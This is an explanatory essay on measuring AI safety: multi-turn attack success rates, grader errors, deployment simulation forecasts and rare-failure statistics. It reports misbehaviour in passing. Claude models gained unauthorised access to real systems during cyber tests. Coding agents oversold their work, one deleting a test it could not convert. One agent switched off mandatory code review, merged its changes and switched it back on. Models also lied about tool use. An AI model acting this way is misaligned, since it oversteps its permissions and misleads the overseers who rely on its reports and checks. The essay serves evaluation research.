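Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations based on the company's own experience, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Single prompts can miss that propensity. In one of the paper's examples, described by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. A model may handle the first message well and respond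 badly by the fifth, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Anthropic therefore recommends that a second model play the user and react to each reply, so the conversation can develop differently each time. A conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate. The scam example shows how harm can build up gradually, but it can't show how often that happens or whether it changes which model looks safest.

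Cisco, which sells security products, compared the two kinds of test on 15 models from five companies, using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. The table gives the attack success rates reported in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The attack success rate is the share of attempts counted as drawing out a harmful reply.

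| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro did worst of these five on single prompts but better than Gemini and Grok in conversation. Another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest rate of all 15 in conversation, about 8%, despite a fairly high rate on single prompts (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). A buyer therefore can't estimate conversation rates by multiplying single-prompt rates by a fixed factor.

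The Amazon results also raise a doubt about the comparison. An attacker who could open a conversation with the same single prompt should do at least as well with extra turns, but the Nova models had lower rates in conversation. The two tests therefore probably differed in more than length, perhaps in their requests or their grading. There were also only about 97 conversations per model, too few to be sure that Claude Opus 4.6 does better than GPT-5.4. Neither problem can easily explain Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point gap, so Cisco's study is good evidence that single-prompt results can badly understate how often a model fails under persistent pressure, though it is weaker evidence about the exact ranking.

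Tools create a further gap, because an agent can use them to do harm without writing anything that a grader would mark as unsafe. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Testing models with a list of harmful requests can't detect that fault, because the harm comes from how the model carries out the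 task rather than from the request.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic writes on its engineering blog that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. In Cisco's test, switching on a single setting, reasoning, lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's conversation rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A test result therefore applies to one configuration, and a company that deploys the model in a different harness needs to test it again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists other harnesses and longer interactions among the areas where the company is still extending its fixed tests.

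### When the grader is wrong

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is its detection rate for unsafe replies, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it marks safe. If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate is

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the failures that the grader catches and the second its false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction:

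p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of replies as unsafe. The true rate of unsafe replies is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 114 are unsafe, and the grader flags 102 of them along with 198 of the 9,886 safe replies. About two-thirds of the 300 flagged replies are therefore false alarms, even though the grader grades about 98% of all replies correctly.

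When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. At a specificity of 0.99, the same measured rate of 3% would imply a true rate of 2.2%, and at 0.97 it would imply zero. Below 0.97 the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one input must be wrong. Suppose experts checked 200 safe replies to estimate specificity and found that the grader had wrongly flagged four. The 95% interval for specificity is then about 0.950 to 0.992, so the true failure rate could be between zero and 2.5%.

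Having experts read every flagged reply often takes less work. In the example, they would read 300 and confirm 102, and dividing by the sensitivity would again give a true rate of 1.1%. This removes the uncertainty about false alarms but not about missed failures. Only about 11 of the 9,700 replies the grader passed are unsafe, so a random check of 300 of them would probably find none. To estimate sensitivity, a tester needs a separate set of replies known to be unsafe, which should resemble the unsafe replies this model produces.

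If the grader has the same error rates for every model, it shrinks the measured differences between models but preserves their order, apart from chance variation. With the grader above, true failure rates of 1% and 2% would appear as 2.9% and 3.8%, so a model that fails twice as often would look only about 30% worse. The order can reverse if the grader's error rates differ between models.

| | True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed failure rate |
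|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 5.7% |
| Model B | 3% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.7% |

Model A is safer but looks worse, perhaps because it explains at length why a request is dangerous and the grader counts the explanation as help. Correcting both models' rates with one average specificity would still rank the models in the wrong order, so the tester has to estimate the grader's errors separately for each model.

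A grader can also be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each system's replies, but the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply sensitivities of 0.76 and 0.90 and specificities of 0.84 and 0.70, so the grader misses more failures in the first system and raises more false alarms about the second.

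Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful reply, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Language models used as graders may also favour longer replies or models from their own developer, according to Business Standard's account of the Anthropic paper, and may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning.

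False alarms are more of a problem in longer conversations. Suppose a grader judges each reply separately, correctly passes 98% of safe replies (a specificity of 0.98), and fails the whole conversation if it flags any reply. If its errors are independent, it will fail 18% of ten-reply conversations in which every reply was safe. The tester should therefore measure specificity on whole conversations.

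Correcting the grader's errors assumes that someone knows which replies are unsafe. Experts may disagree about what counts as hate speech or how much detail about a drug is too much, and the correction can only make the grader agree with the experts who labelled the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore doubt that published accuracy figures mean much when researchers never defined a harmful reply.

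### Comparing attack success rates

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets what they wanted, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, and studies differ in how many tries they allow. A reader therefore needs to know what each rate measures before comparing rates from two studies.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 replies per request for the first method and picked the most promising one for grading, but generated only one reply per request for the second. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the first method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues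 liken it to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. When they repeated part of the experiment on two older models, they concluded that much of the apparent gain came from counting the best of many replies.

Developers' own reports have the same problem. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post, notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Both scores are correct, but only the second accounts for a user who keeps trying.

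Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, which requires a stated definition of harm and population of requests, and the same rule for counting success. Two studies that draw their requests from different lists may fail this condition even if they use the same grader. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity, so the requests must actually be harmful and the grader's errors must not favour one model or method. Confidence intervals don't help with either condition because they cover only chance variation.

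Readers usually can't repair a bad comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. If a study publishes the result of every attempt on every request, readers can recompute the success rate for one try or for fifty. If it also publishes the replies, readers can regrade them all with the same grader.

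## Comparing test results with behaviour after release

A model's failure rate on test prompts differs from its failure rate in use, even if the prompts are well written and the grader makes no mistakes. Testers choose requests that are likely to cause failures, because harmless requests, such as questions about cooking pasta, would tell them very little. Real users make harmless requests far more often than dangerous ones.

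### Reweighting from the test to real use

If prompts fall into types, the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the model's failure rate on one type of prompt, and each w is that type's share of all prompts. The w's can be very different in a test and in real use, even when the f's are the same.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of hostile prompts (those written to draw out harm) and on 0.1% of ordinary ones. Hostile prompts make up 90% of the test but only 0.1% of real use. Then:

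test rate = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 4.51%

rate in use = 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.1% = 0.105%

The test rate is 43 times the rate in use. Dividing later test results by 43 won't predict the rate in use, however, because the two rates depend on different things. Suppose the next version of the model fails half as often on hostile prompts but twice as often on ordinary ones. The test rate would fall to 2.27%, while the rate in use would nearly double to 0.202%.

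The proper correction is to weight each test result by its prompt type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the test. Here, each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 9.99 and each hostile prompt a weight of 0.0011. Reweighting is unreliable when a suite has so few ordinary prompts, because the estimate depends almost entirely on them. A suite of 1,000 prompts has only 100 ordinary ones, and there is a 90% chance that the model passes them all. The estimate is then about 0.005%, which is 21 times too low. If the model fails one of them, the estimate jumps to about 1%, which is nearly ten times too high.

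Like Yu and colleagues' estimates, reweighting also assumes that prompts of one type are equally hard in the test and in use.

Testing with hostile prompts can still be worthwhile. In the example, they cause only 5% of the failures in use, but they cause most of the harm if each of those failures is more than 20 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

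An evaluator can avoid reweighting by sampling prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this, using a method called Deployment Simulation.

The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed account details and other identifying information. They delete everything after each sampled message, and the candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers compare the forecast with the rate the same graders find in a sample of the new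 model's real conversations.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of these are with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't.

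The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

Researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One is Challenging Prompts, a set of tests OpenAI already uses in its launch decisions, built from real prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

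### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives results for eight of the 20 categories. The last three columns count flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.4's unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
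| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | not tested | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | not tested | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | not tested | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The Challenging Prompts results predicted failure rates in real use poorly. GPT-5.4 failed on violence prompts more than twice as often as on sexual content prompts, but in real use its sexual content failures were eight times as common as its violence failures. It passed every test prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud. The researchers converted test results into rates by fitting a line through the results for the three earlier models, and for this category the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0.

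The best-known result is how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). These cases come from three releases and cover only the nine disallowed-content categories that Challenging Prompts tests. They include only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Without that threshold, there are 27 cases, of which the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts 16.

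Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts baseline are for extremism, where no model ever failed a test prompt, so the baseline predicted no change and the researchers marked it wrong. It is fair to count those misses, because Challenging Prompts couldn't detect changes in extremism at all, but the resulting 54% understates how accurate it was in the other categories. Without extremism, the baseline got seven out of ten right and the simulation got nine. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

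The assumption of no change was much harder to beat. The researchers had chosen in advance to score each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. On this measure, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Williams and colleagues report the same comparison for the forecasts registered before release (also 11 of 20) and for the revised ones (12 of 20), and neither gives statistically significant evidence that simulation is better. The final figures include two corrections made after the researchers saw the outcomes. Both made their method look worse, which is some reason to trust the rest of their account.

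OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all the forecasts. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a median error of about 1.5 for both the simulation and the no-change assumption. The correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for no change. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly identifies the common ones will correlate strongly with the real rates.

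The simulation is useful when the rate of a behaviour changes between models. It correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that a developer relying on the old rates would have had no warning about. The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. This comparison slightly favours the simulation, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed.

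### What an error of 1.5 means for a rare failure

Suppose a developer forecasts that a certain failure will occur in 1 in 10,000 replies. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the true rate is either about 1 in 6,700 or 1 in 15,000. Over ten million replies, the developer would expect 1,000 failures and get about 1,500 or 670, which is close enough for most purposes.

But half of the errors are larger than the median of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was more than twice the forecast in five of the 20 categories and less than half the forecast in none, so every error larger than twofold was an underestimate. Judging by this single release, if a developer's limit were 2 in 10,000, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would leave roughly a one in four chance of exceeding it.

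The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2. With an error of that size, there would be 21,000 failures instead of the expected 1,000. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the behaviour, so the audit would have caught it before release. This is one success with a fairly common fault, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

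To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users were the same, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors came from this gap. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, forecasts for later releases should be clearly better, which OpenAI can easily check.

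### Whether the model takes the conversation for a test

Replayed conversations have another advantage, which is that they don't look like tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and tasks and asked it to classify each one as real use or an evaluation. Williams and colleagues report how often it answered "evaluation":

| Source | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
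| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
| Six kinds of traditional evaluation | 98.9–100% |

The traditional evaluations included alignment tests, coding tasks and maths problems. To identify tests, the model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

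These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In an actual forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they don't sound like its own. The match between 5.38% and 5.12% is therefore a best case. It also shows only that the model can't tell test conversations from real ones when asked, though this removes one of the main reasons to expect it to behave differently.

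### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying an agent's session also requires the files, servers and websites the agent worked on. These have changed since the original session, and the evaluator can rarely restore them all. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be worse, because it might cause the damage that the evaluation is meant to forecast.

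Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes what the tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services.

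To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the simulated ending was mistaken for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might spot flaws that this one missed.

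OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The company also used the old sessions to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The published results compare simulated and real rates only for GPT-5.4, so they support the method's realism with agents but don't yet test the accuracy of its forecasts.

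### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT conversations, which are private, but they can replay WildChat, a public set of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to the models and agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether this old public data can replace private data. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the results with rates from real use.

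The WildChat estimates correlated with the real rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider's estimate is 1 in 10,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 900. Such estimates can distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but they are too imprecise to check whether a model meets a limit. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Comparisons based on WildChat identified the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

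Replaying WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in deployment, even though the conversations took place long before the model existed. A replay can reveal a new model's fault as long as the users' requests create a situation where the fault can occur.

In the six categories most related to agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background, the estimates' errors were about 37 times larger than elsewhere. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

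Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which matters for faults such as concealing uncertainty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

The researchers also tried to rank models from different companies. Fifteen models from four developers answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a fixed list of faults. The researchers then compared this ranking with published results, available for 11 of the models, from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings correlated at 0.97.

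The close agreement between such different methods suggests strong convergent validity, but Sheahan and Carroll offer another possible explanation. Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about high-stakes behaviour. The models were also released at different times, and newer ones may simply do better on both measures, so Epoch AI's warning about capability benchmarks probably applies here too. Because an OpenAI model acted as judge, the researchers raise the possibility that its judgements of the company's own models were biased. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The error factors apply only to OpenAI's models, because no other company has compared WildChat estimates of its models' faults with private data.

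### Objections to OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI developed the method, supplied the data, wrote the graders and checked the results. The advance registration and the unfavourable findings make the results more credible, but nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release. If a grader makes the same errors in both, the two rates will agree but both will be wrong. Suppose that a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every case but also flags 50 replies without the fault. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 60, so the forecast will look accurate despite being six times the true rate. Most of the rates in the study are below 100 per 100,000, so even a very low false-alarm rate could distort them this much. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the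 graders for earlier reports. Experts could check for shared errors by reading flagged replies from both the forecast and post-release data.

Graders can miss the same cases as well as raise the same false alarms. They often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deliberate deception. If a future model leaves its intentions out of that reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate of deception will both be too low.

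The method also relies on future users behaving like past ones. In the study, a single model's misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations. But even those can't contain requests that people will make only once a new model or tool can handle them. Because the method replaces only one reply, it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new one, though simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in early trials.

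Finally, the study's rates exclude business accounts, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may well be more common in that last group. The method also can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Measuring real use from outside the developer

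Outside researchers can sometimes obtain real user sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Roughly 5,000 came from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of sessions that open-source developers left in public code repositories, and the rest came from Transluce's staff.

The study measured two behaviours. Overselling means describing the work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. For example, one agent switched off the rule that a person must review new code, merged its changes and switched the rule back on.

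Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. It marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it. This second check reduces false alarms but doesn't catch severe cases that the first judge missed.

| Sessions | Behaviour | Any case | Severe cases |
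|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce staff | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce staff | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Overselling was six times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own, and monitor evasion was about 20 times as common. Differences in models, tasks and working habits may all contribute. Whatever the cause, these behaviours have no single rate in use that a test could predict. To estimate how often an agent will oversell its work, a company needs data from sessions that resemble the company's own.

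According to Transluce, a single user accounts for 41 of the severe monitor evasion cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit review rules. The rate among typical users may therefore be lower than 1.9%. Many sessions also had no check to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9%. A confidence interval calculated as if all the sessions were independent will be too narrow, for the same reason as with near-duplicate test items.

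These percentages are much higher than OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, where GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work as complete in 259 of 100,000 replies, or 0.26%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts replies and Transluce counts sessions. At 0.26% per reply, a session with 50 replies would have a 12% chance of containing at least one case, if the cases were independent. The definitions also differ, and coding gives an agent more opportunities to claim that something works.

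Transluce warns against using its data to compare models, because people chose different models for different tasks. The study also can't show whether safety scores from before release would have predicted these rates, since it didn't include any. But it does provide rates that such scores could be compared with, and the agents' developers neither collected nor graded the data behind them. Transluce has published its raw data, so other researchers can regrade the sessions, which they can't do with the private conversations in OpenAI's study.

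## What a clean result says about rare failures

Overselling and invented tool results are common enough for researchers to count. Other failures, such as giving out a complete recipe for a nerve agent, may be so rare that an evaluation finds none. A model that never fails this way will produce a clean result, but so will many models that occasionally do.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of messages, and a tester tries n messages drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible p, set that chance to 5%:

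(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come back clean, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Kaur's 299 prompts for a rate of 1% fit this rule.

A result of no failures in 10,000 tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. For a product that handles 100 million messages a day, that is up to 30,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million clean tests, and even that rate allows ten failures a day. If one of the 30 million tests fails, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and the tester needs roughly 17 million more clean tests to get back to 1 in 10 million.

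| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 10,000 tests | Failures a day in 100 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 100 |

The middle column also gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result, comparing a model with that failure rate to one that never fails. A clean result nearly rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but it is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in a million, where the likelihood ratio is 0.99.

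Drug companies use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The bound is the highest rate that fits the data, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million samples. Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 samples with no failures.

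### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader makes no mistakes.

Near-duplicate items and repeated replies to the same prompt reduce the effective n. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts and samples 100 replies to each. If the model always fails on 1% of prompts of this kind and never on the rest, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts triggers a failure. The tester would then see 10,000 clean replies and report an upper bound of 0.03%, when the true failure rate is 1%. The correct n is 100, which gives a bound of 3%.

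Failures can cluster this way in real models. Kim and colleagues gave three small models school maths problems built from templates, with the names and numbers varied. On one template, 82% of one model's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7.

The bound also applies only to the kind of message the tester sampled. Ten thousand clean replies to polite English questions don't bound the failure rate for hostile messages or messages in Swahili. If the test messages are harder than real ones, the bound is higher than it needs to be, which is usually better than one that is too low.

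If the grader catches only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). With s = 0.6, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is 5 in 10,000 instead of 3. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and clean tests put no bound on its rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report that there were none.

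False alarms make very large tests laborious. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe replies will produce about 3,000 false alarms in 30 million tests, and somebody has to read all of them before calling the result clean.

### The detection floor of replayed conversations

Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, comes closest to sampling from real use. OpenAI's summary gives its detection floor as 1 in 200,000 messages. The research paper doesn't include this figure, but its sample sizes would explain it. Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, so a fault at that rate would appear once per sample on average, and 37% of samples would miss it entirely. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence.

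The paper's threshold for faults that nobody was tracking is higher. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of a miss below 5%, each kind may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an average of 20 appearances in a sample of this size, or 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. At 100 million messages a day, a new fault just below this threshold could cause more than 2,800 failures daily without contradicting the result.

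Both floors fall slowly as the sample grows. Even a million replayed conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A clean result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model may refuse two requests in a test, yet answer one of them once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to forecast failures at much higher query volumes. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. They then extrapolate from how p rises among the riskiest prompts.

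To make the trend a straight line, they convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows a simple law at the top end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In n prompts, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives

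Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the forecast for the highest elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (The paper prints ln n − b in the formula for Q, which doesn't follow from the step before it.)

This means that the logarithm of the highest p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-riskiest has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000. For 10,000 prompts the forecast exponent is 2.67, so p is about 0.2%. For 100,000 prompts it is 1.78, and p is about 1.7%. If the riskiest prompt had p = 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast less sensitive to any one prompt, but the researchers acknowledge that it still depends on which prompts are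 in the test.

For their main tests, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against much larger sets, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

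| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one bad reply in 10,000 to 500,000 (from 1,000 test prompts) | 20 times | 320 times |

The tail method is clearly better, but its typical error, a factor of 50, is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. For the average error to be as high as 50, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it more often overestimates the risk.

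In the first and third rows, p is the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which researchers can calculate without generating any replies. A model can give the same instructions in thousands of other ways, so these figures aren't rates of harm. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

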